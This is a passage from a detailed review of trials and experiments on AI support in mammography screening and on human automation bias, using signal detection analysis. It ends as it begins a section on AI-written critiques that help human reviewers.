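Newer systems use deep learning, so they learn what cancer looks like from large collections of mammograms instead of relying on features that engineers chose. The main randomised test is the Swedish MASAI trial. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) give its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk, with suspicious areas highlighted.

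Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI cut their reading work by 44 per cent, according to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026). Gommers and colleagues add that interval cancers surfaced within about two years in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The hit rate was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it (p = 0.031), and the false-alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

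These rates give a d′ of 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without it. The criterion, c, is lower with AI (0.66 against 0.77), but only because the midpoint between the curves has moved. A lower criterion alone could not have produced these rates, because on the control group's ROC curve a hit rate of 80.5 per cent comes with a false-alarm rate of 2.6 per cent. That would have meant over 500 more needless recalls in the AI group.

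*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Korea without sorting the mammograms or changing the number of readers. Breast specialists at six university hospitals read the mammograms of 24,543 women. One specialist read each mammogram and recorded a verdict that could not be changed, then saw the AI's score and marks and recorded a second verdict. Cancers found rose from 123 to 140, while recalls rose from 1,100 to 1,113, so false alarms fell from 977 to 973. The specialists must therefore have withdrawn at least four recalls after seeing the AI's output, whereas the marks in Freer and Ulissey's study of early CAD could only add recalls.

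These results are preliminary. As in the older sequential studies, specialists who expect help may search less carefully the first time. The count also excludes cancers that nobody followed up, and these could include some that a specialist first suspected and then dismissed because the AI gave a low score. Chang and colleagues plan to look for these cancers by linking their data to the national cancer registry, with results due after 2026.

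### A German study that depends on its adjustment

The largest study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a woman was in the AI group if at least one of them used the AI software. The software tagged more than half of all mammograms as "normal" before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, it had a "safety net" alert that appeared only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram clear.

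After statistical adjustment, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it (6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000 women) and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000), which again looks like better discrimination. The unadjusted figures look more like a lower criterion for recall, with 6.4 cancers against 6.0 but 44.5 recalls against 38.4.

The groups in PRAIM were not comparable because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI. Some read the "normal" cases with it and switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to cases that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, based on who read them and how the software had tagged them. As a check, they looked for an effect where there should be none and found a difference of 0.8 per cent, with a margin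 of error from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable, but PRAIM's conclusion depends on it, while MASAI's needs no such correction. PRAIM's hit rate is not yet known because the follow-up was too short to count interval cancers.

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a Danish screening programme also improved on both measures after it introduced AI, with detection rising from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women and the false-alarm rate falling from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. But this compares two periods, so other changes in the programme could have contributed. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that the larger and more precise gains in their review come from non-randomised studies, as would be expected if differences between the groups inflated the results.

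### When recalls rise as well

A Spanish trial published in 2026 found more cancers but also more recalls. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two strategies on the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the AI passed low-risk mammograms with no human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This cut their workload by 64 per cent. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, too much to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary reading. (A news report by Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly states that recalls met the standard. It gives the recall rates as 4.8 and 5.5 per cent.)

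About one in seven of the extra recalls revealed a cancer, much the same as for the original recalls, so a lower criterion alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers. If ordinary reading caught between 60 and 80 per cent of cancers, moving along its ROC curve to the new false-alarm rate would have added only 0.1 to 0.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the 1.0 added in the trial. The AI strategy therefore seems to have both improved discrimination and lowered the criterion. Detection and recalls rose in ordinary digital mammography but stayed about the same in tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional image.

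In a simulation within AI-STREAM, general radiologists read the same mammograms as the trial's specialists. With AI, they found 120 cancers instead of 95, and their false alarms rose from 1,453 to 1,570. Their discrimination (d′), calculated using the 140 known cancers, rose from 2.02 to 2.59. Flagging more readily without discriminating better would have added only about 2 of the 25 extra cancers. This analysis probably overstates the benefit of AI, because the specialists had used the same AI to find the 140 cancers, which would therefore exclude any cancer that only an unaided general radiologist suspected.

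The table gives rates per 1,000 women, without AI and then with it. False alarms are recalls minus cancers found.

| Study | Cancers found | Recalls | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 5.0 → 6.4 | about 20 → 21 | 15 → 15 |
| AI-STREAM, specialists | 5.0 → 5.7 | 44.8 → 45.3 | 39.8 → 39.6 |
| AI-STREAM, general radiologists | 3.9 → 4.9 | 63.1 → 68.9 | 59.2 → 64.0 |
| PRAIM, adjusted | 5.7 → 6.7 | 38.3 → 37.4 | 32.6 → 30.7 |
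| PRAIM, unadjusted | 6.0 → 6.4 | 38.4 → 44.5 | 32.4 → 38.1 |
| Danish programme | 7.0 → 8.2 | 30.9 → 24.5 | 23.9 → 16.3 |
| Spanish trial | 6.3 → 7.3 | 48 → 55 | 42 → 48 |

### Better workflows and better readers

AI can help a screening programme discriminate better even if its radiologists' own d′ does not improve. Suppose radiologists have a d′ of 2.81, like the control group in MASAI, and an AI flags 73.3 per cent of women with cancer and 7.6 per cent of women without it, the rates Ciurescu and colleagues obtained for AI alone by pooling nine studies. Suppose also that the AI's errors are independent of the radiologists', and that the radiologists adjust their criterion ideally according to whether the AI flags a woman. Among women without cancer, they would then recall 11.3 per cent of those the AI flags and 0.7 per cent of those it does not. Their overall false-alarm rate would stay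 at 1.5 per cent, but their hit rate would rise from 74 to 86 per cent.

The radiologists' own d′ stays at 2.81 throughout. The real gain would be smaller because people and AI tend to miss the same cancers, but a little over half of it would match the rise in MASAI.

Sorting also changes which mammograms get a second reading. In MASAI's AI group, about 90 per cent of mammograms had only one reader, so second readings went to the women most likely to have cancer. This could also affect how radiologists judge the images, since Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) found in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* that a list rich in cancers can lower a reader's criterion.

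In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group sent 8,032 mammograms tagged "normal" to a joint discussion, which led to 1,905 recalls but only 20 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms, recalls would have been 15 per cent lower than in the control group, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high AI score was enough to send a mammogram to the joint discussion, and that the radiologists did their initial readings without seeing the AI's results. The AI therefore could not have made those readings more accurate. One radiologist plus the AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, with 4 per cent fewer recalls.

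Replacing a reader with AI doesn't always help much. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested AI as the second reader on past mammograms from two English centres, with radiologists settling disagreements. The hit rate was 49.2 per cent with the AI and 48.0 per cent with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8 and 96.5 per cent. The hit rates are low because they include cancers that surfaced over the next three years. The d′ was 1.83 with the AI and 1.76 with two human readers, a very small gain.

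An AI can do well reading mammograms alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of 115,973 British mammograms, Google's system had a hit rate of 54.1 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. Its false-alarm rate was slightly higher, at 5.7 per cent against 4.8 per cent. One possible reason a good AI adds little to a team is that the radiologists who settle disagreements dismiss many of its correct flags.

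The best evidence about individual readers comes from studies where the same person reads with and without AI. In AI-STREAM, one such study, the AI alone found 128 cancers but would have recalled 1,535 women. With its help, specialists found more cancers than they did without it and recalled far fewer women than the AI alone would have, so they did not simply follow it. HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* (2025) reports a test-set study in which AI support made 12 breast screening radiologists more accurate. Neither sorting nor a change in the number of readers could explain that result.

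Weaker readers seem to gain more from AI. In a study covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), an AI workflow raised general radiologists' detection rate and the share of their recalls that were cancers. Specialists showed no significant change in either.

Even these studies do not establish that the radiologists saw cancers more clearly. A specialist who recalls a woman because of a score of 75 has made a better decision, but may still see nothing unusual in the image. A mark at the right spot could instead reveal a mass that the specialist had overlooked. Calculating d′ separately for women with and without an alert could help distinguish these two effects. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which information changed the specialists' minds.

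### How current AI differs from early CAD

The biggest difference between early CAD and current AI is how informative an alert is. In the test set where early CAD marked 82 per cent of women without cancer, a mark was at most about 1.2 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without. At the pooled rates for current AI, a flag is about 10 times as likely. For a reader with a d′ of 2.5, the ideal response is to lower the criterion by 0.08 after an early mark and by 0.9 after a current flag. A large shift was therefore an overreaction to an early mark, but could be right after a current flag.

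The pooled figure averages over large differences between systems and clinics. Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that the area under the ROC curve in a new screening programme could be from 0.73 to 0.96. They also found no measurable improvement in the accuracy of AI alone between studies published in 2019 and those published in 2025.

False marks are much rarer when the software alerts radiologists only to the most suspicious cases. In PRAIM, the safety net appeared 2,233 times, in under 1 per cent of the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. If the software in Freer and Ulissey's study made two false marks per woman, radiologists had to look at about 3,200 marks for each extra cancer found. They also recalled 19 women per extra cancer, compared with fewer than 3 for the safety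 net.

Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed. That count may be too high, because the second reader, or a first reader who was not expecting a safety net, might have caught some of them. It is also not known whether the radiologists were right to reject more than half of the alerts.

The two kinds of aid also enter the workflow at different points. Early CAD only added unscored marks to a reading that the radiologist had to do anyway. Current systems produce a score, which a programme can use to decide who reads a mammogram and whether and when to show an alert. In PRAIM, radiologists see the safety-net alert after reading, as with early CAD, but they see the "normal" tag before they read. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that this tag may reduce needless recalls through automation bias, though the same bias could also lead radiologists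 to overlook cancers that the AI has missed.

A programme that relies on scores must also keep the AI's threshold correctly set. When Google's system ran at 12 British sites without influencing care, the data differed enough from the earlier images that the threshold had to be reset. Without the reset, the AI would have flagged too many women or too few, even if it still ranked them by risk just as well.

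### Whether the extra cancers matter

Finding more cancers helps women only if some of those cancers would have harmed them and earlier treatment makes a difference. MASAI provides the best evidence on this because its two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively, surfaced later. AI therefore helped find about 76 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 11 interval cancers.

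The AI group had 420 known cancers in total, and the control group had 355. Chance may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from cancers in the control group that nobody had found by the end of the follow-up. The size of the improvement therefore depends on which cancers are counted.

| Cancers counted | Hit rate without AI | Hit rate with AI | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cancers in each group, as published | 73.8% | 80.5% | 0.22 |
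| Including 65 assumed hidden cancers in the control group | 62% | 80.5% | 0.54 |
| Only cancers that would come to light within about two years under standard screening | 73.8% | 77% | 0.10 |

The published figures understate the improvement if every cancer counts, but the improvement is much smaller, and may not exist, if the aim is to catch cancers that would otherwise soon cause symptoms. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The Lancet's press text, carried by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, presents the 12 per cent reduction as an effect of the AI, although the trial can't rule out an increase in interval cancers.

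The types of interval cancer give some reason for optimism. With AI, 38 had grown beyond 2 centimetres or spread further in the breast, compared with 48 without it. Another comparison showed 43 cancers outside the luminal A group, which usually has the best outlook, compared with 59 without AI. Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively and did not formally test the differences. They also found that AI improved the hit rate for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ.

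In PRAIM, by contrast, 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were DCIS, and the rise in invasive cancers was too small to be statistically clear (7.8 per cent, interval −4.3 to 21.3). The AI group also had fewer high-grade invasive cancers than the control group (0.6 against 0.8 per 1,000). Using AI to read a mammogram can't change which tumours are present, so either radiologists in the AI group missed more of them or the adjustment left some differences between the groups.

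The extra cancers found with AI in AI-STREAM were mostly of the less dangerous kinds. Eleven of the 17 were invasive, but among cancers with complete records, the specialists had found all 16 high-grade tumours and all 14 cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes before they saw the AI's result. The extra detections may still be useful, because the purpose of screening is to find small cancers early, but some may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms.

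The next screening round could help settle this. If AI finds cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find in that round, but there should be little or no drop if many of the extra cancers would never have grown. Deaths from breast cancer would be the most direct evidence, but the trials have not reported them.

A much larger trial has begun in England and is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If it compares two equal groups and follows them long enough to count interval cancers, it should be large enough to confirm a 12 per cent reduction like the one MASAI observed.

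## Experiments in which the aid is sometimes wrong

Screening trials can show whether an aid improves results overall, but they reveal little about how reviewers respond when it makes a mistake, because those cases are scattered among thousands of ordinary ones. Experimenters therefore build small test sets in which the aid is often wrong. Some choose cases that real software misjudged, and others write the bad advice themselves.

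### Two errors first studied in cockpits

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used automated cockpit aids. They also introduced the distinction between errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a real fire because no warning sounded.

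Research on warning systems separates two habits that lead to these errors. Compliance means acting on alerts, and reliance, in this narrower sense, means assuming nothing is wrong when the aid gives no alert. Frequent false alarms tend to weaken compliance, while an aid that rarely misses a problem encourages reliance. Compliance lowers a reviewer's criterion after an alert, and reliance raises it when there is no alert, as in the contingent-criterion model.

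### Radiologists who receive bad advice

In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied errors of omission in mammography. They gave film readers a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers that CAD had failed to mark, while other readers judged the same films without CAD. The readers with CAD found fewer of the unmarked cancers. The set also included mammograms from healthy women, so d′ and c can be calculated with and without the aid. But the results would show CAD performing worse than it usually does, because the researchers deliberately included so many of its failures.

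*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the opposite error by having nine readers judge 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The false alerts made inexperienced readers more suspicious, but calculating d′ would also require their ratings of the scans with real aneurysms.

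In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, a training set, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied overall accuracy |
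|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the two published rates, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The supposed AI was right 70 per cent of the time. The very experienced radiologists only matched that rate, and the others would have done better by copying every suggestion.

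No radiologist rated the mammograms without advice, so the study doesn't show that accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent, although its figures are often read that way. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to rate, some of the gap would have appeared anyway. It is also impossible to calculate d′ or c, because the study scored each rating as the right or wrong category, not as a decision to recall the woman. The direction of the errors gives a partial clue to how the aid affected judgement. Suggestions that were too high made inexperienced radiologists more suspicious, and swayed them more than very experienced ones (a mean bias score of 4.0 against 1.2).

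Another mammography experiment altered some of the AI's advice and found that experience only partly protected radiologists from automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives rates of 41.7 per cent for the least experienced group and 30.0 per cent for the most experienced.

### When a false alert reassures

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the actual output of a commercial AI. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram in another 14.

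| Cases the AI got wrong | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on the 14 missed cancers | 71% | 39% |
| False-alarm rate on the 14 wrongly marked mammograms | 79% | 61% |

The readers made far more errors of omission with AI, as expected from automation bias. But they raised fewer false alarms on the mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. If automation bias simply meant agreeing with the aid, false alarms would have risen.

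The scores beside the marks may explain this. The software displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many "false alerts" may have marked regions it rated only slightly suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with it. The low scores might reasonably have reassured readers who were already suspicious.

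On the cases the AI got wrong, the readers' median rates give a c of −0.68 without AI and 0 with it, so the readers became less willing to flag. Their d′ fell from −0.25 without AI to −0.56 with it. A negative d′ means that they flagged healthy women more often than women with cancer. This can happen because the researchers selected cases that had misled the software, and similar features can mislead people. The overall d′ cannot be calculated without the readers' results on the 32 cases that the AI judged correctly.

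Eye tracking offers some evidence that readers also searched less. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the undetected cancers to this reduced effort. But a 6 per cent drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain a 32-percentage-point fall in the hit rate. A higher criterion probably accounts for much of that fall. The readers also always used AI in the second round, so familiarity with the test could have changed how they searched.

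### Rare targets and eye-catching marks

People miss more targets when targets are rare, with or without an aid. In a laboratory search task that Kunar (2022) cites in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, observers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, observers seem to stop searching sooner, which can reduce discrimination, and to need more evidence before they report a target.

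Kunar tested aids under these conditions with students she had trained to recognise cancerous masses. Each student searched 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, and a tenth of the images contained a mass. The aid marked the mass with a red box in 60 of the 100 images that had one, marked the wrong place in 20 and drew nothing in 20. It also drew a box on a quarter of the normal images.

In one session the boxes appeared automatically with the image, and in the other the students judged the image first and could then ask to see the boxes.

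| Boxes | Misses | False-alarm rate | d′ from these rates | c from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 26% | 30% | 1.17 | −0.06 |
| On request | 32% | 17% | 1.42 | 0.24 |

Automatic boxes made the students more willing to report cancer. If these rates hold across all 1,000 images, automatic boxes led to 6 more hits and 117 more false alarms. In the second session, the students asked for the boxes on only 34 per cent of images, and no more often when a cancer was present, so that session mostly measured people working alone.

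The evidence on discrimination is contradictory. Kunar's own analysis, which calculated d′ and c for each kind of box, found no overall difference in d′ and a higher c with automatic boxes, the reverse of what the average rates imply. It also sorted images by whether the box was correct, and d′ was higher when it was. This doesn't show that correct boxes helped students see cancers, because anyone who tends to follow an aid will do better where it is right.

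In a second experiment, students always saw the boxes after giving a first verdict. They missed 21 per cent of cancers, compared with 29 per cent when the boxes appeared immediately, and false alarms did not change significantly. This should mean better discrimination, but d′ again did not differ, which Kunar calls puzzling.

Part of the answer may be that the students reported whether a cancer was present but not where it was. The drop in misses came from images where the box was in the wrong place. If a misplaced box convinced a student that there was a cancer somewhere, the answer counted as a hit even if the student never saw the mass. The second look lasted about half a second on average, which left little time for a new search. Kunar acknowledges the problem and recommends that future studies ask people to point to the cancer.

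Kunar argues that her results count against the "safety net" objection to showing marks only after a first search, which is that people search less carefully when they expect help. But she compared late marks with early ones, so her experiment can't show whether either group searched as well as people who expected no help. An eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Kunar cites, did make that comparison and found that readers examined less of the image when they knew CAD would follow.

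### How an alert is worded

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the boxes with written messages beside the mammogram. Across four experiments, 152 students each judged 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer. The aid raised an alert on 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. Two experiments used the alert "Cancer Present" and two used "Cancer Likely". In each pair, one experiment showed nothing when there was no alert, and the other showed "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

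Students were much more willing to report a cancer after an alert than without one, but their discrimination (d′) did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). This shift in criterion was larger when the alert was definite, and also larger when the aid labelled clear images as well. An explicit "Cancer Absent" message seems to have encouraged students to rely on the aid more than the absence of a message did.

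Patterson and Kunar recommend testing "Cancer Present" with no message on the remaining images, because students using that version missed the fewest cancers without raising more false alarms. Average d′ was also higher with "present" than with "likely" (p = 0.03). But each experiment used different students, and no student did the task without an aid, so the wording may have helped or that group may have been better at the task.

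The students also differed widely in how readily they flagged images. In the recommended version, they reported cancer on an average of 16.7 per cent of images, and an average of 67.6 per cent of each student's cancer reports were correct. No single student could produce both figures, because only 10 per cent of the images had a cancer, so a student who flagged 16.7 per cent would be correct in at most 60 per cent of those reports. The averages therefore combine cautious students with others who flagged images more readily.

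Patterson and Kunar measure over-reliance as the difference in errors with and without an alert. An ideal user of the aid would also show this difference, so a large one is evidence of too much trust only if it exceeds what the aid's accuracy justifies. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion uses the aid, which is twice as likely to raise an alert on a cancer as on a normal image. The ideal response is to lower the criterion by 0.46 after an alert and raise it by 0.46 without one. The reviewer would then miss 11 per cent of the cancers with an alert and 39 per cent of those without. Yet the aid would raise their overall hit rate from 77 to 80 per cent and lower their false-alarm rate from 23 to 20 per cent.

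Recall decisions with real CAD show a similar gap. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), readers recalled 7 per cent of healthy women whose mammograms had a CAD mark and 2 per cent of those without one. Among women with cancer, the rates were 58 and 7 per cent. The marks may have swayed the readers, but software and radiologists can also pick out the same bright patch of tissue independently. The study also counted cancers diagnosed years later, so many of those without a mark may have been invisible at the time of the mammogram. Separating these explanations would require readings of the same films by people who saw no marks.

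### A list full of cancers

The prevalence of cancer can change radiologists' criterion even if nobody tells them the prevalence. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without, all from ordinary Swedish screening. New radiologists read the mixed list without AI, then read it again six weeks later with AI. In both readings, as in the original screening, two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed any that either had flagged.

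| Reading | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| List with half cancers, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Same list, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

The radiologists were much more willing to recall women from the enriched list. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that they gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously adjusted. That adjustment makes sense for a list in which half of the women have cancer. But other things also changed. The original radiologists could see biopsy histories and reported symptoms, which the new ones could not, and the new ones knew their decisions would not affect any patient.

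The AI made the radiologists less willing to recall women. The researchers had replaced its developers' threshold with one that an earlier study had set to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. After seeing the AI's output, the two readers changed 168 verdicts from "flag" to "pass", about a third of them wrongly, and only 6 the other way. After the joint discussions, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women but also 23 fewer women with cancer.

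On a list with this many cancers, the change is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. In ordinary screening, with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the same changes in the two rates would mean about 190 fewer false alarms and 0.3 fewer cancers found per 1,000. The AI seems to have moved the radiologists towards a criterion that suited ordinary screening better than it suited the test.

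The rise in d′ from 1.33 to 1.75 suggests that the radiologists also discriminated better, but this assumes equally wide bell curves. If cancers vary more in appearance than healthy breasts, one ROC curve fits all three human readings. A line through the z scores of the first two predicts a hit rate of 74 per cent at the radiologists' false-alarm rate with AI, and the observed rate was 75. The line requires cancers to vary nearly three times as much as healthy breasts, which is a lot, and the original radiologists had extra information. Still, the criterion clearly shifted, and the figures do not rule out that this was the only change.

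### Following bad advice and wasting good advice

Perception experiments provide a cleaner test of how well people combine their judgment with an aid's. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether images of coloured dots contained more orange or more blue, with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. They compared participants' aided d′ with the values predicted by several strategies for combining the two judgments. It was closest to the predictions for the two least efficient strategies and well below the ideal. Graded advice, which showed how confident the aid was, helped no more than a plain answer.

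The inefficiency can reduce accuracy considerably. A person who is right 77 per cent of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the aid's, would be right 95 per cent of the time if they weighted the two judgements ideally. If they tossed a coin at every disagreement, they would be right only 85 per cent of the time, less often than the aid alone.

Research on automation bias finds that people trust aids too much, while other research finds that they make too little use of them. Both can be true of the same person. Someone who tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the aid will accept half of its wrong advice and reject half of its right advice. An experiment that covers only cases where the aid is wrong will measure how much wrong advice people accept, but not how much right advice they reject.

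The Swedish radiologists behaved a little like this. Their hit rate with AI, 75 per cent, was exactly midway between their rate without it and the AI's own rate, and their false-alarm rate was slightly below the midpoint. They judged 80 per cent of the women on this list correctly with AI, up from 74 per cent without it, but simply adopting the AI's verdicts would have given 82 per cent.

### Better aids can leave harder errors

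Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than those a good system makes naturally. In the face-matching study by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers judged commercial systems' own false matches without seeing the systems' verdicts, so the study measures how well people catch an algorithm's errors rather than automation bias. Reviewers discriminated worst at the strictest security setting, which produces fewer false matches but leaves the hardest ones.

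Algorithms of similar accuracy also differed in how easy their errors were to catch. At the strictest setting, reviewers' d′ ranged from 1.06 for one algorithm's false matches to 1.44 for another's. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore look at which errors a system makes as well as how many.

Even at that setting, the untrained reviewers caught about 80 per cent of the false matches, which Edakoth and colleagues present as support for human review. But the reviewers also rejected 33 per cent of the true matches. If 100 of every 10,000 matches were false, they would catch about 80 of those and wrongly reject nearly 3,300 true ones. Reviewers may reject fewer true matches in practice, because the researchers chose true matches that the algorithms had scored as least similar. Three-quarters of the pairs also showed different people, which may have made reviewers expect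 a mismatch.

### From test sets to ordinary use

When an experiment includes a lot of wrong advice, the effects of that advice are easy to measure but appear more common than they are in practice. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers and marked the mammograms of 14 of 20 healthy women. Marks were therefore slightly more common on the mammograms of healthy women than on those of women with cancer, so readers who ignored the AI's scores would have learned nothing useful from whether it marked a mammogram.

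The net effect on cancers found depends on how much the aid helps when it is right. Suppose readers' detection rate always falls by 32 percentage points on the cancers that the AI misses. If the AI misses 35 per cent of cancers, as in this test set, the rate must rise by 17 points on the rest to break even. If it misses 10 per cent, a rise of 3.6 points is enough. Experiments that report results only for the AI's errors omit the gain on other cases, so readers can't calculate the net effect from them.

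The loss could also be larger or smaller in practice. A reader who sees many wrong suggestions in an hour may become suspicious of the aid. One who has used it for years without noticing a mistake may stop checking when it flags nothing, so errors of omission could be rarer in ordinary use but more likely whenever the AI misses something. In Hall's report, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced readers who are used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse, and she recommends that clinics test their systems regularly.

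On false alerts, evidence from one screening programme suggests that radiologists trust the AI too little. DOTmed reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI served as a third reader, radiologists recalled only 4.6 per cent of women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2 per cent of those flagged by a single radiologist. The researchers told AuntMinnie, in *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that this behaviour may hide some of the AI's potential benefit. Whether radiologists were wrong to recall so few depends on how many of the women they did not recall had cancer.

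Studies that include all of an aid's output, right and wrong, can find both a net benefit and automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct initial judgment in 7 per cent of cases. Because the experts gave numerical estimates, d′ and c cannot be calculated without a cut-off between normal and abnormal.

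An aid can also direct attention to the right place. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that 12 breast screening radiologists were more accurate with AI on a test set, and eye tracking showed that they also looked longer at regions with actual lesions. This is some of the best evidence that an aid can improve a reader's own discrimination, though looking longer at a lesion doesn't necessarily mean seeing it more clearly.

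Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews evidence of a slower effect that a single experiment cannot detect. In a randomised trial, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. But in a separate before-and-after study, the share in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after doctors began using AI routinely. The doctors may have become worse at spotting adenomas or less ready to act on doubtful ones. The detection rates cannot show which, because they count only the adenomas found. Differences between the patients examined before and after could also explain the fall.

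## Experiments with AI-written critiques

OpenAI ran two of the main tests of whether AI-written critiques help reviewers, one on summaries in 2022 and one on computer code in 2024. In both, reviewers reported more problems in the work when they had AI critiques than when they didn't, but neither test measured how critiques affect reviews of sound work.

### Eight critiques for every summary

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, paid reviewers read a question about a long text and a summary that answered it, then wrote as many criticisms of the summary as they could. They worked alone for half of the reviews, and for the other half they also saw up to eight critiques by a language model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was. Reviewers could copy a critique into their list with one click and edit it there.

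With AI-written critiques, reviewers criticised 78 per cent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 per cent without them, and the average rating they gave the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional criticisms concerned minor faults or missing information, but reviewers also reported more serious errors.

Reviewers used only some of the suggestions they saw. In an early trial, they averaged 0.74 criticisms per summary without help, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight. They used so few partly because many suggestions were near-duplicates. In one published sample, all five of the model's critiques were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and two proposed a wrong correction.

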